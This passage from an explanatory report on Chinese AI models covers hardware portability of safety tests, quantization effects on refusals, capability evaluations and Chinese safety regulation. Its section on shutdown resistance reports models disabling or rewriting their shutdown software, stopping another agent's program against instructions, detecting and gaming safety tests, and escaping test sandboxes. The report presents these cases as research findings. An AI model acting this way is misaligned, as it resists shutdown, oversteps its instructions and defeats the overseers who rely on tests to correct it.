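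China's embassy in Washington called such allegations groundless. DeepSeek had already given a more specific answer about its R1 model in a 2025 Nature paper. It said that R1 had not learned its reasoning by copying OpenAI's models, but that the web pages used for pre-training contained some text generated by those models. This is plausible, because such text is common online. DeepSeek's response addresses the accusation about R1 but not Anthropic's later one.

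Anthropic has the account records and is well placed to recognise a coordinated campaign. It also competes with these companies and used its findings to argue for chip controls. Outsiders can't check how much of the collected text went into training, or how much it helped. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, 13 million exchanges would contain 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. So distillation can't replace pre-training, but it could still be valuable in post-training, where a small number of good examples can teach a model a new skill.

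To the extent that Chinese developers rely on it, they have traded some of their dependence on American chips for dependence on American models. Anthropic and OpenAI can close accounts much faster than the US government can write a chip rule, though new accounts are also easier to get than new chips. A developer can reduce this dependence by letting its model learn more from its own practice, as Yan plans to do with the next version of M4, but that requires more of the computing power that he said MiniMax lacked.

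## A safety-testing system moved to Huawei chips

Anyone can run an open-weight model on whatever chips they have, so a laboratory might test a model's safety on Nvidia hardware while a company serves it from Huawei's. The test results carry over only if the model behaves the same way on both. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes how much can go wrong when a system is moved to Huawei chips. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, set up two systems, one of which grades the safety of other models, on a machine with 16 Huawei Ascend 910 chips.

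### The two workloads

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the judge in the grading system. Twenty models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.6, each answered tens of thousands of questions about safety and values. The judge scored each answer against criteria for that question, deducted points for general faults, and output the result in a fixed format.

Only the judge ran on Ascend, so the study provides no evidence of how the twenty models would behave on Huawei chips. However, a faulty judge could distort the scores of all twenty.

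The judge was a compressed version of V4-Flash that uses 8-bit numbers and takes up about 300 gigabytes. Yu ran two copies, each spread over eight chips.

The second workload was a version of V4-Flash that can read images. Yu describes it as a medical model but scored it on MMMU and MMMU-Pro, two general tests with questions about pictures. The model used 16-bit numbers and took up about 540 gigabytes, so one copy needed all 16 chips. Because its attention design allows each layer to be split among at most eight chips, Yu used a two-stage pipeline with eight chips in each stage.

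### Twelve patches and a silent fault

Yu used Huawei's plug-in for the serving program vLLM, which runs on top of CANN. The two workloads ran correctly only after twelve patches to the plug-in's source code. For example, the plug-in set aside memory for sparse attention only if the model was labelled as text-only, so the image model started normally and then crashed on its first real prompt. Several other faults had gone unnoticed because the standard text setup has no pipeline.

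The most worrying fault corrupted data inside the model without causing a crash. V4-Flash passes several parallel streams of numbers for each token from layer to layer, and the streams normally differ. When the first eight chips passed data to the other eight, the plug-in merged the streams into one and copied the result into all of them. The later layers worked with this corrupted data, but the model kept producing answers. Yu's patch sends all the streams across and merges them only at the end.

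This fault occurs only with a pipeline, so it affected the image model but not the safety judge. A similar fault in a judge would be hard to notice, because the judge could still return well-formed verdicts with plausible scores.

Yu groups the problems into eight classes:

| Class of limitation | Example |
|---|---|
| Immature software with missing features | The twelve patches |
| Fragile ways of splitting a model among chips | The silent corruption |
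| Faults in low-level operations | Crashes under sustained load, with invalid memory addresses |
| Immature graph compilation, which prepares a sequence of operations in advance | A warning that the feature is experimental and may hang |
| Unreliable advanced features | Speculative decoding, in which a small component guesses the next token and the main model checks it |
| Limits on performance | Start-up times of several minutes |
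| Poor reliability and error messages | A separate program had to check the service every 30 seconds and restart it after a failure |
| Fragmented software | A working setup depends on exact versions, patches and settings |

Yu switched off two features that would have made the image model faster, in order to get correct results. The first, sequence parallelism, divides a text among chips, but the plug-in inserted the image data at full length, so the sizes no longer matched. The second, which combines the steps that send tokens to experts, needed token numbers that were missing during a start-up check. Yu also ran the image model without graph compilation to avoid crashes, and found that the judge was most reliable without speculative decoding.

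The judge worked best with about four streams of requests at a time. With six or more, requests piled up, total output fell, and more verdicts timed out or came back unreadable. This could bias a safety test if long answers time out more often, because a model that writes at length would lose more of its grades than a terse one.

### How much one field study can show

Yu's evidence is one person's experience with one machine and one version series of the plug-in (0.13). Yu did not run a controlled comparison with Nvidia chips, so it's unclear how many of these problems a GPU would have avoided. Both workloads were unusually demanding, and Yu expects later releases to fix several of the faults. DeepSeek's later service on the Ascend 950DT suggests that skilled engineers can overcome most of them.

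Yu concludes that both workloads eventually ran correctly. The image model scored 57.8 percent on 900 MMMU questions and 48.0 percent on 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions, at least as good as the same model in its original software. The margin of error with 900 questions is about 3 percentage points either way, so this check would catch serious corruption but could miss a small change. Yu reports no accuracy check for the safety judge. A simple check would be to grade a few hundred of the same answers on Nvidia hardware and compare the verdicts.

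### How a tiny error changes an answer

Two chips can give different answers even when both work properly. A chip rounds numbers as it calculates, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI. Just above 1, the numbers BF16 can represent are about 0.0078 apart. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 doesn't change that. Different chips divide long sums among their processors in different ways, so small differences in their results, known as numerical divergence, are normal.

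They matter when two words are almost tied. Suppose a user asks for something harmful and the model is about to choose the first word of its reply. On an Nvidia chip, "Sorry" scores 10.00 and "Sure" scores 9.99. If these are the only candidates, the probability of "Sorry" is

$$\frac{e^{10.00}}{e^{10.00} + e^{9.99}} \approx 50.25\%$$

On an Ascend chip, a rounding difference raises the score of "Sure" by 0.02, to 10.01, so "Sure" now has the 50.25 percent probability. If the software always takes the most likely word, the model refuses on the Nvidia chip and starts to comply on the Ascend chip. Every later word depends on the earlier ones, so the two answers may have little in common.

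Many services instead pick each word at random, weighted by its probability. The chance of "Sorry" then falls only from 50.25 to 49.75 percent, or five fewer refusals in a thousand such cases. Rounding errors can therefore change many individual answers while barely changing how often a model refuses.

Yuan and colleagues found that a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run, but gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent in another. They also tested a small reasoning model on 12 combinations of Nvidia chip, number of chips and batch size (how many prompts the chips process together). Its accuracy on a 30-question mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three questions. The variation disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic.

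A model's answers can change even when the chip stays the same. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) replaced a single multiplication routine on one Nvidia GPU, and all 64 answers in the largest comparison changed. In repeat runs of a smaller set, each version reproduced its own answers exactly. The changes were concentrated where the top two candidate words had nearly equal scores.

The rounding errors on Ascend don't seem unusually large. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts repeatedly alongside varying sets of other prompts, and found that word probabilities varied about as much on an Ascend 910 as on three Nvidia GPUs. But they measured how much each chip's results varied from run to run, not how far Ascend's results differ from Nvidia's.

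Engineers can remove these differences by making every chip do the same operations in the same order, though this usually slows the computation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that guarantees identical results on different types of GPU.

### Arithmetic, compression and software faults

A model moved from Nvidia to Ascend chips may change because the chips do arithmetic differently, the model is compressed to fewer bits, or the software has faults or different settings.

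Ordinary rounding seems to have little effect on safety. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) gave small models the same prompts in batches of different sizes, which changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. An automated grader marked 0.51 percent of safety results as changed, but a reviewer who read 63 of those cases found only 17 real changes in behaviour, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16 percent. In a follow-up test, software that keeps the arithmetic the same for every batch size removed the changes.

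Compression can do much more damage. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared compressed versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Refusal rates for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points in seven of the 11 versions made with two popular 4-bit methods, although the quality of their writing held steady or improved. A company that checked only quality could easily have approved these seven. In versions with 8-bit parameters, refusal rates changed by at most 2.6 points.

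The 8-bit results are somewhat reassuring about Yu's judge, though the judge also used 8 bits for intermediate values, which can add errors. The drops at 4 bits may not apply to models trained to work with 4-bit numbers.

Developers also compress the KV cache, which can change many individual answers while barely changing the overall refusal rate. According to *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), the model Mixtral-8x7B refused 120 of 320 harmful requests with a 16-bit cache and 116 with an 8-bit one. Twelve refusals had turned into compliance, and eight other answers had become refusals. At 2 bits, between half and nearly all of the tested models' refusals turned into compliance.

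A company's choice of model can matter more than how it compresses the model. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five models refused between 10.2 and 74.9 percent of harmful medical requests before compression. That range was wider than any change compression caused.

Compression can complicate a move to Ascend because chips support different number formats. *Mind the Gap* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that Huawei's software offered very limited support for running compressed models, including 4-bit multiplication. A company that changes chips may therefore have to convert its model to another format.

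The same study is the most direct comparison of Nvidia and Ascend hardware. Wen and colleagues built about 100,000 test programs from pieces of real models and ran them on five kinds of chip. Of the 87,840 that ran on all five, about 95 percent gave matching results on an Ascend 910B and an Nvidia H200. AMD's chip matched the H200 in 99.8 percent of cases and Intel's in 99.6 percent. The researchers also found 13 faulty operations in Huawei's software, most of them used in training. But the inputs were random numbers, so the 5 percent mismatch rate doesn't show how often a chatbot's answers would change.

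Results from other chips suggest that the choice of hardware makes little difference to a model's accuracy when the platform is well supported. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran the same prompts on Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, and accuracy usually differed by less than one percentage point. The main exception was DeepSeek V3.1, which invented answers to 14.4 percent of trick questions on AMD's chips and, at most settings, to between 6 and 8 percent on Nvidia's. Roig, who works for an AI company, suspects that different versions of vLLM caused the gap, rather than the chips. The study didn't include Huawei's Ascend chips.

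Software can also change safety results when the chip stays the same. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical weights on one type of Nvidia GPU with six serving programs. The success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, varied by 8.9 percentage points for a small DeepSeek model, while a Llama model was consistently robust. The DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test varied by 16.6 points, and much of that came from settings users might never notice. One program penalised repeated words by default, and turning this off raised the score by 11.7 points. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) also finds that the serving program can change scores significantly, and recommends that evaluators publish its name, version and settings.

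None of these studies compared refusals on Nvidia and Ascend chips. If the number format is the same and the software is correct, the overall refusal rates will probably be close. But a test on Nvidia chips can't show that the Ascend software is correct, and it would miss problems like Yu's silent fault. Differences could also be deliberate, since researchers have shown that someone can build a model to behave differently on different hardware.

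### How China Telecom checks accuracy across hardware

China Telecom and Huawei engineers faced similar problems when they trained the TeleChat3 models on Ascend chips. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes their checks, which start with single operations. The engineers compare the chip's result with a correct result calculated on an ordinary processor with at least 32-bit precision. They accept larger errors when an operation involves more additions. For 16-bit numbers, the limit rises from 0.004 for fewer than 2,000 additions to 0.2 for 200,000. They also keep extremely small values out of the test inputs, because dividing by such a value can turn a harmless error into a large one.

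Next they compare whole models. They use the same vocabulary, settings, starting weights and data on both platforms, and begin with a tiny model on a single chip. If the training error matches, they add chips and make the model larger until a difference appears. They then save the intermediate values on both platforms and look for where the values start to differ.

Before one training run on thousands of chips, engineers used this method to find a serious mismatch. The first measurement of training error was the same on both platforms, so they knew that the forward calculation was correct, but the results differed once the model began to learn. They traced the difference to one software framework, which inconsistently applied weight decay, a rule that shrinks the parameters slightly at each update. After they fixed this, the training curves matched.

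The team repeats these checks whenever it changes how it splits a model among chips. Such a check could have caught Yu's silent fault, which appeared only when the model ran in a pipeline. Yu recommends a similar layer-by-layer comparison against a version known to work.

Other developers report that training gives similar results on different hardware. In *MindVL* (2025), models trained on the same data with an Ascend framework and with one from Nvidia's ecosystem scored within 1.5 points of each other. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the training error of a Ling 2.0 model differed by less than a thousandth on average between Nvidia's Hopper chips and other, unnamed chips.

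These checks cover accuracy and learning but not safety. An operation can pass with an error of 0.004 and still help change which word the model chooses when two words' scores are only 0.01 apart. Someone still has to measure how often the finished model gives harmful answers on each platform.

### A practical test on two platforms

An evaluator could run the same harmful prompts three times:

| Run | Chip | Version of the model |
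|---|---|---|
| A | Nvidia | Original number format |
| B | Nvidia | The compressed version that the company serves |
| C | Ascend | The same compressed version |

The difference between A and B shows the effect of compression, and the difference between B and C shows the combined effect of the chip and its software. If the company doesn't compress the model, A and C are enough. All runs should use the same prompt template and word-selection settings. The Ascend run should also use the company's own software under a realistic load, because some of the faults Yu reported appeared only under those conditions.

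The evaluator should compare the rates of harmful answers and not the exact words, which will often differ for harmless reasons. The number of prompts depends on how small a difference matters. Suppose the true rate is 2 percent on one platform and 4 percent on the other. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, each platform needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.04 \times 0.96)}{(0.04 - 0.02)^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

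prompts. The evaluator would expect about 23 harmful answers on one platform and 46 on the other. To tell 2 percent from 3 percent would take about 3,800 prompts on each.

This formula assumes the two sets of answers are independent. Because both sets answer the same prompts, the evaluator can count how many answers changed in each direction, which usually requires fewer prompts. If 2.5 percent of answers became harmful on Ascend and 0.5 percent became safe, about 590 prompts would be enough.

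Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the platforms are equivalent. If each gave 23 harmful answers to 1,140 prompts, the true rates could still differ by a little over one percentage point. The evaluator should decide in advance what gap is acceptable.

A few more precautions would make the result easier to interpret:

- **Repeat run A.** Roig found that two servers with the same Nvidia chips differed by 2.4 points in how often one model invented answers.
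- **Add ordinary questions.** If the model also gets worse at these, the problem is probably a general fault and not a specific loss of safety.
- **Use one judge on one platform, and have people read the answers whose grade changed.** In the batch-size study, 46 of the 63 changes that the reviewer checked were grading errors.
- **Report every missing answer.** A timeout is neither a refusal nor a safe answer.

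The test needs little computing. At the speed DeepSeek reported for the 950DT, generating 1,140 answers of 500 tokens one after another would take about 70 minutes. Getting access to the chips is harder. BIS has warned against using Ascend chips, so an American laboratory might need a licence for run C. A Chinese laboratory or the company that serves the model could do that run and publish the answers. Outsiders could then grade them alongside answers they had generated themselves on Nvidia chips.

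## Safety tests of Chinese open models and what developers must disclose

Anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission. In 2026 the US and British governments and several private groups tested Chinese models, either by downloading them or through the developers' public services. The official tests mostly measured what the models can do, not whether they behave safely. Chinese law requires safety tests before a chatbot opens to the public, but most results stay private.

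### The US evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its results on 1 May. CAISI (2026) tested only the model's capability. It ran V4 Pro on Nvidia H200 and B200 chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the setup. The results apply to a V4 Pro service on Huawei's Ascend chips only if the software on those chips works correctly.

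CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two are not public, so developers can't easily train their models on the questions. One is PortBench, which CAISI built to test how well a model rewrites command-line programs in a different programming language. The other is a restricted set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, though a few outsiders may have seen these puzzles.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
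|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
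| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All five | Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

A plain average would treat a hard question like an easy one. CAISI instead borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the probability that the model solves it is

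$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

A program searches for the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the full table of successes and failures. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight and scaled the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80 percent of the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 24 percent of the time.

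To turn scores into a time gap, CAISI fitted the same kind of statistical model to scores from 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks. It then drew one trend line through the best public American models and another through the best Chinese ones, which runs about eight months behind. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had suggested a gap of only about two months.

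### How reliable the eight-month figure is

The gap comes mostly from three benchmarks. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but by no more than 7 points on the other six. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known public tests, or these three tests may happen to measure skills on which American developers have worked harder. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the tests that made DeepSeek look worst, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

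Equal weighting makes the choice of benchmarks matter more. Hacking and abstract reasoning are each measured by a single test, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only part of the task set. The method also gives each model a single overall ability score, which describes V4 Pro poorly because the model beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but was far behind on hacking. The results on individual tests are more useful for judging cyberattack risk or choosing a mathematics assistant.

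CAISI's parent department also runs the US chip controls, and a finding that Chinese models are behind suits that department. But CAISI published its formula, scores and token budgets, and outsiders can repeat the public tests on the same weights.

The figure could also understate the gap, because it compares only released models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on Chinese AI labs, estimates that Zhipu releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. The American companies therefore probably have better models than the ones CAISI can test.

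More recent estimates are similar. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months in late November.

### What V4 Pro costs to use

CAISI compared V4 Pro's price with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model it found with similar ability and a similar price. For tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

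The range is wide partly because the two companies price tokens differently. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input for V4 Pro, more than twice the $0.75 OpenAI charged for GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's price for cached input was $0.0145, about a fifth of OpenAI's, and its output price was 23 percent lower. At these prices, a step in which an agent sends 100,000 tokens, 97 percent of them cached, and gets 1,000 back costs about 1.0 cent with V4 Pro and 1.4 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. With nothing cached, the same step would cost about 18 cents with V4 Pro and 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

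These are prices to customers, so they don't show how much computing each model needs or how efficient the chips behind it are.

### Tests of hacking ability

In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, then widely seen as China's strongest model. They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to turn known kinds of software flaws into working attacks. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 percent.

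The difference was largest for the most serious kind of attack, which gives full control of the target system. The leading US models achieved this on 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 on none. Because there were only 41 tasks, Kimi K3's true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 7 percent.

Within weeks, the result was out of date as a guide to Chinese models in general. On 14 August Zhipu reported that its new GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, according to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, with 84.5 percent to 83.8. Zhipu may have used different settings from the two governments, which could explain part of the jump from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. But a regulator who relied on the July figures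 in September would have badly underestimated the capabilities of the models people could download.

### Models that resist being shut down

In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through its public API. They tested behaviour rather than capability, checking whether the model goes beyond its instructions, evades oversight or manipulates people. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) reports that DeepSeek gave the group no money, free computing or special access.

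In one evaluation, the model received a warning during a task that it would be shut down, and it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent. Fangcun's researchers attribute the behaviour to the model's "drive to finish the job". The large drop supports this explanation, since a model determined to survive would have less reason to obey the instruction. Still, an operator might forget the instruction, and even a 2 percent rate would mean many disabled shutdowns if thousands of agents were running.

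In a longer task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. It did better than earlier V4 versions in several other tests, including blackmail scenarios.

A month later Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, ran similar tests on a DeepSeek model. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the service provider's guardrails and in 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). These guardrails are filters that run around the model on the provider's servers. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get them, so the 40 percent figure is more relevant to open models.

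An outside tester who uses a company's interface can't see which chips process the requests. DeepSeek serves V4.1 Flash from Ascend machines, but its software also supports Nvidia's, so Fangcun's results could come from either or both. The tests therefore measure the service customers get, but can't show whether the hardware affected the results.

Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes research on this problem by the Singapore lab Neo Research. The lab tested DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu models in fictional scenarios, originally designed by Anthropic, that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. Within a few months, the rate at which Chinese models recognised such tests rose from almost zero to near the American level. The American model Claude Opus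 4.5 recognised them nearly 80 percent of the time.

If a model behaves well only because it has detected the test, it will look safer than it is, and Fangcun's 39 percent would be too low. The figure could also be too high, if a model responds to an obviously artificial scenario as if it were a game and does things it wouldn't do in real work. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports Neo's view that Western labs such as Anthropic have invested heavily in research on this kind of risk, while Chinese labs have concentrated on capability.

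### Safeguards on open models

A company that keeps its model private can restrict users and tighten safeguards later, but users of an open model can remove its safeguards by changing the weights. Some Chinese models also have weaker safeguards to begin with. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* quotes a finding by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, that one domestic reasoning model's rate of harmful output tripled when users tried to provoke it. CAISI has also begun to examine safeguards, and its assessment of GLM-5.2 covers them along with agent security and capability.

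Strict safeguards can also hinder legitimate security work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

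### What Chinese law requires

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Before opening a service to the public, a company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*. The service must also uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that undermines state authority. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) calls this system a release gate.

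TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, describes the assessment. It lists 31 kinds of risk, such as political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions and checks the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000. At least 90 percent of those answers must be acceptable. The company also needs two other sets of questions. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of one set and at most 5 percent of the other, so a model that refuses everything would fail. The document also covers longer-term dangers that companies should watch for, including AI that deceives people or copies itself, but sets no pass mark for them.

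After release, a company that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies, credited China for its binding rules on labelling and incident reporting.

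The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI for the first time. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. It does not require developers to run any specific test or publish anything, so its effect depends on later rules. The amendments also raise the top fine for the gravest network security failures to 10 million yuan.

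Courts may matter more. Under a Supreme People's Court opinion, the provider of a software-based AI service is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). A company that skipped tests for its agents could therefore find it harder to defend itself.

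These rules fit open weights badly because the Interim Measures cover services for the public in mainland China, and a file of weights is not a service. A developer could in principle publish weights for users abroad without registering a chatbot in China, though most large developers run one there anyway. According to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, one paper describes the exemptions for open-source AI as vague and warns that they could create risks.

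The tests are the same whichever chip a model runs on. TC260-003 mentions chips mainly where it calls on companies to consider whether their supply of chips and computing power is secure and continuous. Companies must assess a model again after an important update, but the document doesn't specify whether moving the same model from Nvidia to Ascend counts as one. A company could therefore pass the tests on one type of chip and serve the public on the other.

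### Voluntary rules on extreme risks

China addresses the dangers that most worry Western safety researchers, such as AI helping people build biological weapons or escaping human control, mainly through voluntary frameworks. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published one of these, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, now in version 2.0. It defines red lines, levels of risk that no developer should accept. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network for this work, launched in February 2025. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), it describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

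On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its own policy, which refers to those red lines. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with the best models already available. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
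|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | After the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the best closed models | After a further analysis against the red lines, strict mitigation and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the best closed models | Only if the remaining risk is well short of the red lines, and with the committee's approval |

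Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the guardrails of its online service, which is the right way to test a model that people will download. Approval for the online service doesn't cover the downloadable weights.

The weakness of these levels is that they compare a model with other open models, which keep changing. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is slightly better at hacking than any open one, which puts it in L2. If a rival releases a stronger open model the next day, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 even though it hasn't changed. This makes some sense, because DeepSeek's model would no longer give attackers much that they couldn't already get. But if every developer reasoned this way, each release would weaken the safety standard for the next, and the least careful company would set it for all of them.

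DeepSeek also judges its own compliance. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's teams, and invites outside experts when it sees a need. 刘 doubts whether such promises will hold when safety conflicts with profit. The tiers depend on capability and release channel, so changing chips does not affect them either.

Other developers have also begun to delay or restrict releases. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. MiniMax found that M4 could break published encryption schemes, discover serious unknown flaws in widely used code, and chain flaws together to escape from a sealed test environment and attack the company's own systems. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*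 that MiniMax has restricted some of these capabilities in the general release and will offer them only to a few approved research institutions in China. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents foreign evaluators from testing M4's most dangerous abilities directly.

### How much developers publish

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model. For nine models, or 1.1 percent, the result was available by the launch date. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The other 13 presumably had some disclosure that didn't identify the model clearly enough.

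The companies may have tested more than 3.6 percent of their models, since the law requires tests of public services and companies can keep the results private. The count also gives small variants the same weight as flagship models, so a developer that publishes one model in ten sizes and tests only the largest would score 10 percent. Even so, the low figure for results at launch matters. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 but didn't publish a detailed safety evaluation until its Nature paper in September, after people had been downloading the weights for eight months.

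The leading American developers publish more, and earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic release each major model with a system card, which describes the model's capabilities and safety tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists outside groups that tested American models before release, including CAISI, the British institute, Apollo Research (deceptive behaviour) and SecureBio (biological risks). These testers aren't fully independent, because a company may review their findings before publication or publish only its own summary. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. V4 Pro's pre-training took about a tenth of that, so an efficient model can be close to the frontier and still fall outside such a law.

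A developer's nationality is not a reliable guide to its safety practices, though. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest grade and failed only China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral, which came last.

People at Chinese AI companies offered another explanation to the Asia Society's researchers at a Shanghai conference in July. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. Several people argued that US chip restrictions leave the labs with less computing power for tests. The arithmetic doesn't support this very well. CAISI's hacking benchmark has 285 tasks with a budget of a million tokens each. Running all of them on V4 Pro would take about

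$$2 \times (4.9 \times 10^{10}) \times (2.85 \times 10^{8}) \approx 2.8 \times 10^{19}$$

operations, or about three millionths of the model's pre-training. Long contexts would add to this, and a full programme includes many such tests, but the total would still be tiny. Skilled staff and a few weeks' delay before release are probably the larger costs, and publishing results that already exist costs almost nothing.

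### Testing in US policy

American policymakers disagree about what to do with Chinese models that fail safety tests or have not been tested. A joint report of 20 November from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that Chinese open models are already common in the US economy, that much of their use is hard to track, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour and security. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) favours mandatory safety tests for all models, whatever their origin. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) also rejects a general ban but favours combining tests with selective restrictions.

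The US government can test an open-weight model without China's help, as it did with V4 Pro. Acting on the results is harder, because the government can't recall the weights of a model that fails. It could forbid certain uses, such as in federal agencies or power grids, but a company that runs the model on its own machines may be the only one that knows.

### US-China talks on AI safety

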